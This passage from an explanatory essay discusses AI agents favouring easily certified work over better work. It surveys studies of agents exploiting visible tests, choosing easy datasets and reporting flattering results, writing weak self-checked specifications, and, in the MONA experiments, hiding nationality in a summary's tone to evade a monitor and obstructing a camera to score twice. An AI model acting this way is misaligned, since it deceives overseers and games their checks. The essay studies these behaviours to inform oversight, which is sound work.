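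The training algorithm helps explain this. It scores each attempt against its group's average, so correct and wrong programs in the same group are reinforced equally if they pass the tests. Wrong code gets all the reinforcement only when every passing attempt in a group is wrong, which happened in 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one pass.

Zhang's result does not show that training on weak tests is harmless in general. The models were tiny by current standards and the problems were short. An average can also hide losses on particular problems. On new problems whose tests were known to be weak, the copy trained with weak tests scored 1.6 points lower than the other copy in the first model family, but higher in the second. Moya and colleagues, using a different imperfect verifier, saw correctness fall as reward rose.

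More importantly, the experiment lacks the conditions that would produce a bias towards certifiable strategies. In the invoicing example, training favours patches because the tests confirm them more often than redesigns. In Zhang's experiment, a correct program should pass the weak tests at least as reliably as a wrong one. The reward may fail to discourage errors, but it does not train the model to avoid correct work. An experiment on the bias would need tests that often reject the better solution, like the overly strict ones OpenAI found in SWE-Bench Pro.

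### How much of the shortfall is a choice

The trend with model strength in SpecBench suggests that inability explains part of the gap. Weak and strong models score almost equally well on the visible tests, so the weak ones can evidently pass tests of single features. They may lack the skill to design a system whose features share information. But the trend does not rule out that weaker models choose to do only what the tests require. A stronger model may find the sound design easier, or may have been better trained to follow users' intentions, and either would make it less likely to settle for the minimum.

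An experiment by Zhao and colleagues better distinguishes agents that cannot do the work from those that have no incentive to do it. The researchers left the held-out tests unchanged and added visible tests that combined features, first simple ones and then some about as hard as the held-out tests. An agent that lacked only the incentive should then improve, while one that lacked the ability should not.

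On a database task the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so about three quarters of it came from something other than inability. However, this task has only 11 held-out tests, so the improvement amounts to roughly three tests. On several other tasks the gap barely changed, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that those combinations were hard to implement. On the C compiler the gap grew by 25 points, as the agent struggled to satisfy more tests at once.

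Even the improvement on the database task may not reflect a choice by the agent. The added tests gave the agent a reason to make the features work together, but they also showed exactly what that required. Although the specification already described this requirement in words, an agent can misread written instructions or lose track of them during a long task. Three quarters is therefore the most that choice could explain on this task, and the true figure may be much lower.

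Inability is especially plausible for the largest systems, where the worst gaps occur. In MirrorCode, another benchmark from Epoch AI, agents rebuild existing programs without seeing the original code, and hidden tests compare the outputs. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, rebuilt 56% of the programs and that no model rebuilt any of the largest. One run on a large task lasted 19 days and cost $2,600, so limited budgets are not the only reason agents fail. However, when models failed to rebuild a program, they still typically passed at least 90% of the tests. This shortfall is much smaller than in SpecBench's worst runs, so causes other than inability remain possible, but the two benchmarks differ too much for a direct comparison.

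Zhao and colleagues also inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. Much more often, an agent had written separate code for each feature, with no common record of the information the features needed to share. One database built this way passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. They do not regard this pattern as deliberate. An agent that fixes one failing test at a time can produce such a program without ever considering a sounder design, but the process still favours what the tests can confirm.

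None of these studies recorded which alternatives an agent had considered, so they cannot give a single percentage for how many failures came from choosing the option that was easy to certify. They positively show such a choice in almost none of the failures. It could explain up to three quarters of the gap on the database task, but little or none of the gap on tasks where extra tests changed nothing. Among the changes that maintainers rejected, it could mainly explain those that worked but were poorly written. It cannot explain the wrong programs in Zhang's experiment, because correct ones would have earned the same reward.

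In one run on the C compiler task, the search produced a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. It also produced a program that exploited the visible tests, passing 97% of them and none of the held-out ones. The search chose the exploit over the genuine compiler, which was clearly the better program, because the exploit scored higher on the visible tests. However, the search program, not the language model, made this choice, following a fixed rule.

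A finished compiler would have passed the visible tests too, so the genuine program was at a disadvantage only because it was incomplete. Halfway through, the invoicing redesign might also fail tests that the old code passed, while a patch would pass them within minutes. An agent or search program that compares scores at that point would drop the redesign, even if the finished version would have passed every test.

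## Agents that choose their own tasks, measures or claims

In the coding benchmarks, somebody other than the agent wrote the tests. But agents increasingly decide what a check will cover. A research agent may pick the dataset on which to evaluate its method, and a coding agent may write the specification that a proof checker applies to its code. Such an agent can make success easier to certify by choosing an easier check, without changing the work.

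### A seller who picks the test

DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, study a seller who can choose how to test the asset for sale. At first, the seller knows no more about its quality than the buyers do. The seller privately picks one test from a list. The test may produce a result that the seller can prove, or it may produce nothing, perhaps because there was no time to finish it. The seller then shows the result or claims to have none, and buyers pay what they expect the asset to be worth. They learn which test the seller picked only if the seller shows a result.

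Suppose the apple seller can choose between the two counting machines from the earlier example, one that works half the time and one that works nine times in ten. A silent seller would get about 41 if only the first machine existed, and about 24 if only the second did. DeMarzo and colleagues call this figure the test's nondisclosure price, and they prove that the seller picks the test for which it is lowest. They call this result the minimum principle.

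To see why, suppose buyers expect the seller to use the first machine, so they pay 41 for a silent seller's box. A seller who secretly uses the second machine still gets 41 when silent but more often has a good count to show, and so averages 57 instead of 50. Buyers will therefore come to expect the second machine, which lowers the price of a silent seller's box to 24 and returns the seller's average to 50. The seller would still pay up to 26 to use the second machine, because a seller who took no test would get only 24.

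So far, the principle helps buyers because it favours more reliable and more informative tests. The preference for risky projects that Ben-Porath and colleagues found is a special case, because a riskier project spreads out buyers' estimates as a more informative test does.

But the nondisclosure price depends only on the results the seller hides, not on how finely it reports the results it shows. With the machine that works half the time, a simple test that certified only "more than 41 apples" would have the same nondisclosure price as an exact count. The seller would prefer the simple test if it were slightly more reliable. If it worked 60% of the time, for example, the seller would choose it with a pass mark of about 39, even though the buyers' mean squared error would be about 8% larger than with the exact count.

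The seller also sets the pass mark too low. If only pass/fail tests are available and they work half the time, the seller chooses a mark of 41, which is also the price of a box when the seller reports no result. A box that passes sells for 71, even if it holds 45 apples and is worth much closer to 41. Prices are most accurate when the pass mark is halfway between the two prices, which change with the mark. In this example, that mark is 62. DeMarzo and colleagues conclude that a regulator could make prices more informative by imposing a minimum standard.

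In an extension of the model, sellers learn something about quality before they choose a test, and those with good news pick harder tests to set themselves apart. An agent that knew its redesign was sound would also have a reason to choose a demanding test, if the overseer noticed how demanding it was. Buyers in the model do notice, because a disclosed result reveals the test. An automatic rule that records only whether the agent's own tests passed gives the same credit for passing any test, so the agent would do best to choose one it could not fail.

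### Research agents that choose datasets and results

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source "AI scientists", Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. These systems carry a machine-learning project from the first idea to a written paper. The researchers invented a task, sorting strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that neither system could have been trained on it.

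The researchers first asked each system to choose four of 20 datasets on which to evaluate its method. The datasets had random names and appeared in a new order each time. The only clue to difficulty was the best previous accuracy on each dataset, which was higher for the easier ones. A comparison condition omitted these scores.

The AI Scientist v2 produced 1,000 research plans in each condition, of which about a third named the datasets they would use. Its choices leaned heavily towards easy datasets when it could see the previous scores:

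| Previous scores | Easy | Moderate | Standard | Hard | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | 47.1% | 16.4% | 11.5% | 9.0% | 15.9% |
| Hidden | 18.0% | 17.9% | 22.6% | 18.2% | 23.3% |

Agent Laboratory ignored difficulty when choosing datasets. In 82.4% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice, it took the first four datasets on the list, and removing the scores lowered this only to 79.6%.

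The pattern in The AI Scientist v2 looks like a preference for an easy test, although datasets with low previous scores would have left more room to show progress over earlier work. The system may have favoured high accuracy for its own sake, or treated a high score as a sign that a dataset was well established.

The evidence that the systems select results after the fact is stronger. Both run several experiments and use an internal scoring step to decide which to build on or report. Luo and colleagues took five experiments from each of 20 projects, ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed only the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. Machine-learning researchers are supposed to keep test data for one final measurement, so the reversal should not have affected which experiment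 the systems picked.

| Experiment picked, by training and validation results | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Such selection inflates the score more when the test set is small. If five methods are each right half the time and their errors are independent, the best of the five will score about 0.6 percentage points too high on 10,000 test examples, the number used here, and about 6 points too high on 100.

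To test for data leakage (using test data in training), the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the labels at random. A method that learned the rule perfectly would then score about 80% or 70%, so a score well above that limit would be suspicious. Neither system used the test data in training. However, five of The AI Scientist v2's 20 runs exceeded the limit, three of them with a perfect score, because the system had used only part of the data or made up its own. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs, one of which scored a point above the limit. Some of the resulting papers did not mention the change. Here a system did replace the assigned check with an easier one, though perhaps only because smaller datasets take less time to run.

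In the last test, the agents had two equally valid measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to strings with many shapes and the other to strings with many colours. Added errors made accuracy look worse on one measure than on the other. When the instructions listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was the less flattering one. When the colour measure came first, it reported both in 17 runs and only the more flattering one in the other three. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither measure in 16 of its 40 runs and used others instead. Luo and colleagues found arbitrary choices in this test but no sign of deliberate misuse.

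These systems ran on models that are well out of date, so the rates may not hold for newer agents. More recent agents still choose selectively among results, at least when a prompt gives them a view to support. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent's prompt stated a belief on one side and told the agent to analyse the data rigorously. The agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 for its report.

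Agents with opposite beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round. The gap in their results widened over later rounds as they tried different analyses, and again when they picked which one to report. On immigration, it reached 72% of the gap between human research teams with opposing views. A smaller gap appeared even after the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real connection between immigration and attitudes.

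Reviewers who checked the reports one at a time did not detect this bias. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 analyses, and most of the human experts on each panel agreed for 31 of a sample of 40. The reviewers saw a summary of the chosen analysis but not the other 99. The review passed both sides about equally often, so the bias came from the stated beliefs. But an agent can still choose its conclusion when the check approves most reasonable analyses.

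An agent can also loosen its rule for judging a result. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), two agents received a prompt to pick, among defensible analyses, the result closest to a given hypothesis. With this prompt, one agent adopted a rule that counted either of two findings as support in five runs out of 20, up from one. If each finding had a 5% chance of appearing by accident and the two were independent, such a rule would nearly double the chance of false support. With so few runs, though, the increase could be due to chance.

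### Claims that an agent can test before it makes them

In the experiments of Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?*, an agent designs machine-learning pipelines and explains its choices. It picks input features, a type of model and the model's settings, and makes claims such as "this feature is important". A verifier then contradicts each claim by removing the feature, swapping the model or changing the setting. It retrains the pipeline and records how far accuracy falls. In its basic form, the score for an explanation with k claims is

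score = (1/k) · Σᵢ max(0, Q − Qᵢ)

where Q is the accuracy of the original pipeline and Qᵢ is its accuracy when the verifier contradicts claim i.

Because the score is an average, an agent can raise it by making fewer claims. Suppose an agent makes eight claims, and contradicting each of the first four lowers accuracy by 2 points, while contradicting any of the last four has no effect. If the agent omits those last four, its score rises from 1 to 2, although the pipeline is the same. The version of the verifier used in the experiments tests some claims together, so omitting one does not always raise the score.

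The agents did not learn to make fewer claims on their own. Even when the search weighted the verifier's score far more heavily than accuracy, the number of claims did not trend downward. But when Lee and colleagues explained the scoring rule and asked for fewer claims, the agents made 18% to 35% fewer on four of the six datasets. The ordinary feedback did not include the number of claims, and each run lasted fewer than 40 rounds, so the agents had little opportunity to learn that shorter lists scored better.

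In another experiment, some agents could test the effect of removing a feature up to four times before committing to a pipeline and its explanation. Such an agent might learn which features matter and explain its pipeline better, or it might just discard claims that fail. Either would raise the share of claims that the verifier confirms, so Lee and colleagues decided in advance to look at the number of claims as well. A higher share would suggest better reasoning if the number of claims stayed about the same, and selection if that number fell.

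Four of the six datasets showed the pattern for selection:

| Dataset | Claims per round, without and with access | Share confirmed, without and with access |
|---|---|---|
| Madelon (synthetic data) | 25.6 → 14.8 | 0.50 → 0.51 |
| Credit-G (credit scoring) | 12.4 → 11.7 | 0.40 → 0.50 |
| Breast cancer recurrence | 10.5 → 10.3 | 0.38 → 0.41 |
| Butterfly images | 15.5 → 14.3 | 0.49 → 0.50 |

Most of these changes are no larger than the differences between two runs of the same set-up. Only the drop in claims on Madelon and the rise in confirmed claims on Credit-G stand out, so no dataset clearly shows both. The Madelon result also fits selection poorly. If the agent had dropped only failing claims, 11 of its 26, its confirmed share would have risen to well over 80%. The share barely moved, so the agent probably dropped sound claims as well as unsound ones.

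Lee and colleagues also measured the explanation score on data that the agent had never used. When the agent had access to the verifier, the score fell from 0.034 to 0.016 on Credit-G and from 0.188 to 0.095 on Madelon. An overseer watching only the share of confirmed claims would have seen a small improvement on both datasets. But the scoring method caps the drops it records for pipelines with few features, which mainly affected agents with access, so the cap may explain part of the decline. On a dataset of shop product descriptions, where the cap did not apply, the score fell from 0.069 to 0.024, but it varied widely between runs. Lee and colleagues call their evidence preliminary, and it covers only one language model and a verifier they designed.

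### Specifications that are easy to prove

A formal specification states precisely what a program must do, so that a proof checker can check the code against it. For the invoicing service, a full specification might require the total to equal the price times the quantity, plus tax. A weak one might require only that the total is never negative, and a program that always returns zero would satisfy that. An agent that writes its own specification can make the proof easier by requiring less of the program, or by excluding awkward inputs such as refunds.

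In *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured how complete such specifications are. They gave four language models 400 programming problems, 100 each in C, Java, Rust and Python. For each problem, the model received a requirement in plain English and the outline of a function. It wrote a specification and then the code, and a standard verifier for the language tried to prove that the code met the specification.

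A separate automatic procedure compared the specification with a hidden list of obligations that the researchers had drawn up from the requirement. To get credit for an obligation about the program's behaviour, the specification had to imply it. For conditions on the inputs, the listed condition had to imply the specification's condition, so a specification got no credit for excluding inputs that the program should handle.

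On average, 71.0% of the programs passed the verifier, but only 44.1% passed it with a specification that covered the whole requirement. So for nearly four in ten verified programs, the proof covered less than the user had asked for. On the C problems, DeepSeek V3.2 wrote 34 programs that passed the verifier, but only 8 of them had a complete specification.

The researchers then had the models list the requirements before writing the specification, and check the result against the list. Average coverage rose from 72% to 78%, but the share of programs that passed the verifier fell to 65.6%. The share that met both conditions rose only slightly, to 45.6%. On the Rust problems, Kimi-K2.7-Code's coverage rose from 70% to 76%, while the number of its programs that passed the verifier fell from 91 to 60. If training had rewarded only passing the verifier, it would have favoured the less careful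 method.

However, the models' code passed the verifier more often, in 87% of cases on average, when the researchers supplied their own complete specifications. Completeness was therefore not what made the proofs hard. A good specification guides the model in writing the code. Qian and colleagues suggest that the fuller specifications the models wrote themselves may have been needlessly complicated or too strict.

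The models may also have written weaker specifications through lack of ability rather than by choice, since current models are much worse at writing specifications than at writing code. In *VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark of competitive-programming problems, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.5% of the problems but correct specifications for only 57.2%. The figures for Claude Opus 4.7 were 95.4% and 27.2%. *SWE-Proof* (2026) found the same weakness when agents worked from reports of faults in real software. Asking an agent to write and prove its own specification did not help it fix the faults, but giving it a correct specification raised its success rate from 85.0% to between 94.0% and 96.2%, depending on the proof system.

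The risk is clearer when an agent may rewrite the specification after a failed proof, because the quickest repair is to delete the part that failed. *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) reports that repair led to better verified code only when a rule barred deleting requirements from the specification. Qian and colleagues avoided the problem by freezing the specification during repairs. On the C problems, repairs raised the number of DeepSeek V3.2's programs that were verified from 34 to 60, but the number of those with a complete specification rose only from 8 to 11, because repairing the code cannot restore a requirement missing from the specification.

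Checks that a model places inside its own program can be just as empty. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) gives the example of an assertion that a list has a length of at least zero, which is true of every list. Many of the assertions that models wrote were too weak to catch faulty versions of the program. Again, the models may lack the skill to write stronger ones. Researchers could test whether a model chooses weak specifications by telling it in one condition that only the proof counts, and in another that somebody will also compare the specification with the requirement. If the model wrote fuller specifications in the second condition, lack of skill would not explain the weaker ones in the first.

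### Choosing which task to do

Some agents also choose what to work on. Suppose the invoicing agent can take one job from a list. Correcting a rounding error is worth 3 to the company, and the tests would confirm the correction 95% of the time. Sorting out duplicate customer records is worth 5, but the chance that any check would confirm the improvement is only 30%. Under the fixed scoring rule used earlier for the patch and the redesign, an agent with an outcome weight of 0.2 expects a score of 2.88 for correcting the rounding error and 2.2 for sorting out the records, so it corrects the rounding error. The company sees a successful repair and may never ask about the records.

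For now, it is a prediction of the theory that agents will choose tasks, measures or claims whose success is easy to certify. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that the McNamara fallacy, the habit of attending only to what one can measure, influences which problems AI scientists work on. But this is a position paper, and they do not measure how agents choose.

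*An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) describes a possible mechanism. In one well-known design, an agent proposes a change to a program that trains a model, runs a short training session and keeps the change only if a chosen score improves. According to the paper, such loops tend to settle on small refinements of the best version so far unless they get outside direction. The loop discards changes that would improve the score only after longer training. The rule for keeping changes would produce this pattern even if the agent had no preference for safe ideas.

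Researchers could check the prediction by giving an agent the same list of jobs twice and changing only which jobs come with tests. They would have to tell the agent how valuable each job is to the company, because the agent might otherwise reasonably assume that people write tests for the work they care about most.

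## What checkable behaviour gains, and when it is worth the loss

To measure what is lost when an agent prefers certifiable work, someone has to compare its choice with the best available option, which requires knowing which option is best. An overseer who is told that a redesign is worth 10, but cannot check the claim, does not know whether the redesign is better than the easily checked patch, worse than it, or harmful. An agent that prefers the patch in this situation may be doing what the overseer would want.

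### How sure an overseer has to be

Suppose the tests certify that the invoicing patch is worth 6, and the agent claims that its redesign is worth 10. If the claim is true, the company gains 4 by accepting the redesign. If it is false, the redesign is worth −5, because it damages old invoice records and nobody notices for months. Let p be the probability that the claim is true. On average the redesign is then worth

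10p − 5(1 − p) = 15p − 5

This is more than 6 only if p is above 11/15, or about 0.73, so an overseer who is 70% sure of the claim should still insist on the patch.

If a false claim would cost the company H instead of 5, the threshold becomes (6 + H)/(10 + H):

| Value of the redesign if the claim is false | Probability needed to accept it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 |
| −5 | 0.73 |
| −50 | 0.93 |
| −500 | 0.992 |

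The limits that Ben-Porath and colleagues found on the agent's loss do not cover the last three rows, where the redesign can do harm.

The agent's own assurance does little to raise p. An agent with a sound redesign will say it is worth 10, but so will an agent that has misjudged its redesign or learned in training to sound confident. If they all make the claim equally often, the overseer learns nothing from it. Searching longer for good ideas can even lower p. If an agent considers ten unsound designs and has a 10% chance of mistaking each one for excellent, there is a 65% chance that at least one will look excellent.

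Having an engineer review proposed redesigns can help. Suppose half of them are sound, and the engineer approves 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones. An approved redesign is then sound with probability 0.82. A company that accepts approved redesigns and otherwise takes the patch averages 6.7 instead of 6. But agents may learn to make unsound redesigns look convincing. Once the engineer approves more than about a third of the unsound ones, approval no longer raises p above 0.73, and the company should go back to patches.

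When valuing the patch, the overseer should also account for how many passing changes maintainers would reject. If half of all certified patches were worth 6 and the rest nothing, the average would be 3 and the threshold for the redesign would fall to 0.53.

An agent trained on test results applies no such threshold, and may write the patch even when it is certain that the redesign is sound. Its preference protects the company when p is low, but leaves the company 4 worse off when the redesign is sound.

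### Rewarding only the steps an overseer can endorse

In the Go program AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol, its 37th move looked like a blunder to top players, who later recognised it as brilliant. Go has an exact rule for who has won, so a strange move that wins is a good move. When the reward is imperfect, a strange plan may score well only because of a flaw in the reward, and an overseer may be unable to tell whether the plan is good.

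Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that gives up such plans. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning teaches an agent to choose each action for the total reward it will bring over the whole task. MONA teaches the agent to choose the action a that maximises

rᴵ(a) + rᴬ(a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward. The approval rᴬ is the overseer's estimate, made without seeing what happens next, of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can see why each step would help.

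MONA does not favour the invoicing patch the way same-day tests do, because an engineer who reads the proposal and understands why the redesign would make later changes easier can approve the redesign at once. The agent loses credit only for benefits the engineer cannot foresee.

Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, with the same rewards for both. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for valid and correct tests, even if they didn't cover the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the reward for passing also reinforced the earlier choice of tests, so the model learned to write correct but trivial tests. Under MONA, writing easy tests brought no later benefit. The MONA model earned less reward in training but wrote code that did better on held-out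 tests.

In the second setting, a model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the invented data, the correct decision always matched nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English woman than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinarily trained model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's score barely changed.

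The penalty probably did not teach the model to hide nationality. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still hid it. They suspect the model tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

The third setting was a simple grid on which an agent had to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a block going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to obstruct the camera with one block and score twice, but the MONA agent did not. The researchers also added random errors to the overseer's approval. As the errors grew, an agent needed to plan further ahead to complete the task at all.

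This last result comes closest to measuring the loss. In all three settings, the researchers built in a bad strategy for MONA to block, so the reward lost under MONA was reward nobody wanted the agent to earn. None of the settings contained a good strategy that the overseer could not foresee. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would make a discovery like AlphaGo's move difficult or impossible, but their experiments do not show how much value an agent would lose that way.

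The size of that loss depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. Under the safest rule, the overseer approves an action only if it would help them finish the task themselves, which rules out most superior plans. Under a looser rule, the overseer approves an action if they can see its use, even if only the agent could carry out the rest of the plan. Farquhar and colleagues expect that this will often be the right choice. The overseer could also ask a research team or the traders in a prediction market, who would understand more plans. But traders who spotted the hidden nationality in a loan summary might bet on a high score without telling anyone.

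The problem returns when approval depends on results. In another loan experiment, the researchers based approval on the decisions that a second, fixed model made from each summary. The agent learned to pass nationality to that model through the summary's tone.

MONA also does not prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as hard-coding the expected test outputs, and an agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about one action. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using it on the systems of early 2025, where they thought better monitoring would be enough. They meant it for agents whose plans people can no longer judge.

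### Accuracy given up for answers that people can check

A different approach lets the agent find its own solution but trains it to explain the solution so that a weaker judge can check it. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on school mathematics problems.

In one experiment, training a model only to get the right answer raised its accuracy but made its solutions long and eventually almost unreadable. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution made more mistakes and worked more slowly than with solutions from before the training.

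The researchers then trained two models against each other. A small verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger prover was told to be either helpful or sneaky. In the helpful role it earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that did. The researchers retrained the verifier on a mixture that included the new solutions, and over several rounds it became harder to fool. By the end, people judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as those from before training, and the prover produced correct solutions much more often than before.

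The model trained to give checkable answers was still less accurate than the model trained only for right answers, a difference Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports accuracies of 60% for the checkable model and 80% for the other.

Whether it is worth giving up those 20 points depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and relying on a wrong one loses L. If people could never spot the less legible model's errors and relied on all its answers, they would average 0.8 − 0.2L. If they could spot every error in the legible model's work, they would average 0.6. The legible model would then be better whenever L was greater than 1. In practice, people would spot some of each model's errors and miss others, so the break-even value of L would be higher.

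The loss may also be avoidable. Kim and Lee trained one model to solve the problems and a second to translate the first model's solutions into a form that a small verifier could check. The translator had to keep the solver's answer and did so 99.8% of the time.

| Model | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for right answers | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
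| Ordinary prover-verifier training | 22.3% |

The comparison with ordinary training may make the translator look better than it is, because the ordinary prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could have caused much of the ordinary prover's loss. They also did not test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check.

Later measurements of existing models found no consistent trade-off between ability and legibility. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave weaker models the opening part of a stronger model's reasoning and recorded how often they could finish the problem. Across 12 open-weight models, more accurate models tended to produce slightly less useful reasoning (a rank correlation of −0.39). The most accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, came eleventh for usefulness,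 but Kimi-K2-Thinking, the third most accurate, came first. Its reasoning was long and repetitive, so it would take longer to read. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also found a weak and inconsistent relationship between a model's ability and how easily others can monitor its reasoning. For one small model, the relationship was negative in mathematics and positive in coding.

If a translator could do the same for software, the company could let its agent design freely and ask for a checkable justification afterwards. But both prover-verifier experiments trained their verifiers on problems with known answers, and there is no known answer to how easy an invoicing service will be to maintain.

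### What happens when everybody insists on what they can check

Each decision to take the patch may be sensible, yet together they may produce a bad result. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes this happening to a whole society. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly, such as persuading somebody to vote for a candidate, but not for helping that person decide whether the candidate deserves the vote. Police can likewise reduce reported crime without preventing any crime.

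People and institutions already favour goals that are easy to measure over those that are not. Christiano argues that machine learning will widen this gap because it can try enormous numbers of strategies against any measure it has. He expects people to notice the problems and improve their measures for a while. As the system grows more complex, he expects this work to become too hard for human reasoning and to depend on trial and error, itself judged by some easy measure.

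The same could happen to the invoicing company on a smaller scale. Suppose each patch makes the code slightly harder to change and so lowers the value of every later patch by 0.1. After 40 patches, the next one is worth 2, and the threshold for accepting the redesign has fallen from 0.73 to 0.47. An overseer who compares the options one repair at a time will miss this effect of earlier patches.

*Some thoughts on risks from narrow non-agentic AI* objects that the argument for such a drift depends on strong competition pushing people into trade-offs they later regret. Christiano replied that he expects measurable goals to become easier to pursue relative to others, so the people and organisations pursuing them will do better under the competition that already exists. He said he was not predicting stronger competition.

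Carl Shulman raised a different objection in the comments on *What failure looks like*, where he argued that the slow drift would be unstable. He expected people with fairly well-aligned AI to use it to build better-aligned AI and to reverse problems such as websites that manipulate users for clicks. If they had lost the power to do this, he thought, they would soon lose control altogether. Christiano's own median forecast was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

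Shulman's remedy requires people, or AI systems they trust, to recognise what has gone wrong. In 2020 Christiano gave a reason this might be difficult, using the term "inaccessible information". *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* explains that a model may learn something accurately because it helps with predictions, yet no reward reliably makes the model report it honestly. Training can reward only what the trainer can assess, so a model that gives whichever answer will score best does at least as well in training as one that reports what it has learned.

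An agent that has read a lot of code may be able to predict, with good reason, which designs will be easy to maintain. But if its training rewarded such predictions for sounding plausible, the company cannot tell a well-founded prediction from an invented one. The company is then right to distrust the agent's predictions, but it loses more useful information by doing so as agents learn more.

Christiano considered some ways out, including the possibility that an honest answer takes less computation, because a model that tailors its answer has to work out the truth and then also decide what to say. He saw no clear way to build a training method on this. The *Reply* also leaves open how to recognise an honest model when nobody can compare its statements with the facts. This is less of a problem for maintenance than for a claim that can never be tested, because engineers will eventually find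 out how hard the code is to change.

### When checking costs more than the work

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build an economic model around the cost of verification. The cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, but the cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly because it depends on people's time and experience. Catalini and colleagues argue that the gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to verify, which they call the measurability gap, will keep growing.

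They divide work into four zones:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

The patch belongs in the safe industrial zone, and a redesign that an agent can write in an afternoon but engineers cannot assess belongs in the runaway risk zone. Catalini and colleagues point out that the first widely used AI products, such as chat, images and short pieces of code, produced work that people could check in seconds.

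When time for checking is scarce, an agent is best used on the work that yields the most value per hour of checking. Suppose engineers have 40 hours a week to check an agent's work, and a patch takes one hour to check while a sound redesign takes 20. Checking patches yields 6 units of value an hour, and checking redesigns yields half a unit. The company should have the agent write every worthwhile patch first, even though a redesign is worth 10 units and a patch only 6.

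Companies may also skip the check, which Catalini and colleagues argue can benefit the company while others bear the risk. If customers would suffer 4 of the 5 units of harm from a bad redesign, the company's threshold for accepting a redesign falls from 0.73 to 0.64. It would then accept some redesigns that are, on average, worse than the patch for everyone taken together. Catalini and colleagues propose liability rules that would make companies bear such harm themselves.

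They also expect human checkers to become scarcer, because agents will take over the routine work that teaches junior staff to judge quality. An AI checker may share the blind spots of the system it checks, which makes it a risky substitute.

The gap grows if checking remains tied to human time, but some kinds of checking, such as running a proof checker, take almost none. Kim and Lee's translator is meant to make each solution easier to check, though only a test with people could show whether it does. An agent can also reduce the time an overseer needs by designing its work to be easy to check. A preference for checkable strategies therefore narrows the gap, but partly because the agent leaves undone valuable work that nobody has time to check.

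### Proofs and designs

In formal mathematics, an overseer can require checkable work and lose very little. If a sound proof checker accepts a proof, the stated theorem follows from the axioms, whatever the agent's motives or method. The agent can therefore use a method as unexpected as AlphaGo's 37th move, and the overseer doesn't have to understand it or trust the agent.

The certificate does not show whether the theorem was worth proving. An agent rewarded equally for every accepted proof could prove thousands of statements about sums of small numbers. A mathematician can often spot this by reading the statements, which are usually much shorter than the proofs. The agent may also neglect promising conjectures that it cannot yet prove, which is harder to notice.

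The invoicing redesign has no equivalent of a short theorem, and nobody can certify its later benefits on the day it is delivered. The company does not need such a certificate, because it can lower the threshold by limiting the harm the redesign could do.

For example, the company could run last year's orders through the redesigned service and compare the invoices with the originals. This would say nothing about maintenance. But if it ruled out damage to the records, so that a bad redesign was merely worthless, the threshold would fall from 0.73 to 0.60. The company could go further by keeping the patched version ready and returning to it if the redesign disappointed. If a failed trial cost 1, the company would end up with 5 instead of 6, and the trial would be worthwhile whenever

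10p + 5(1 − p) > 6

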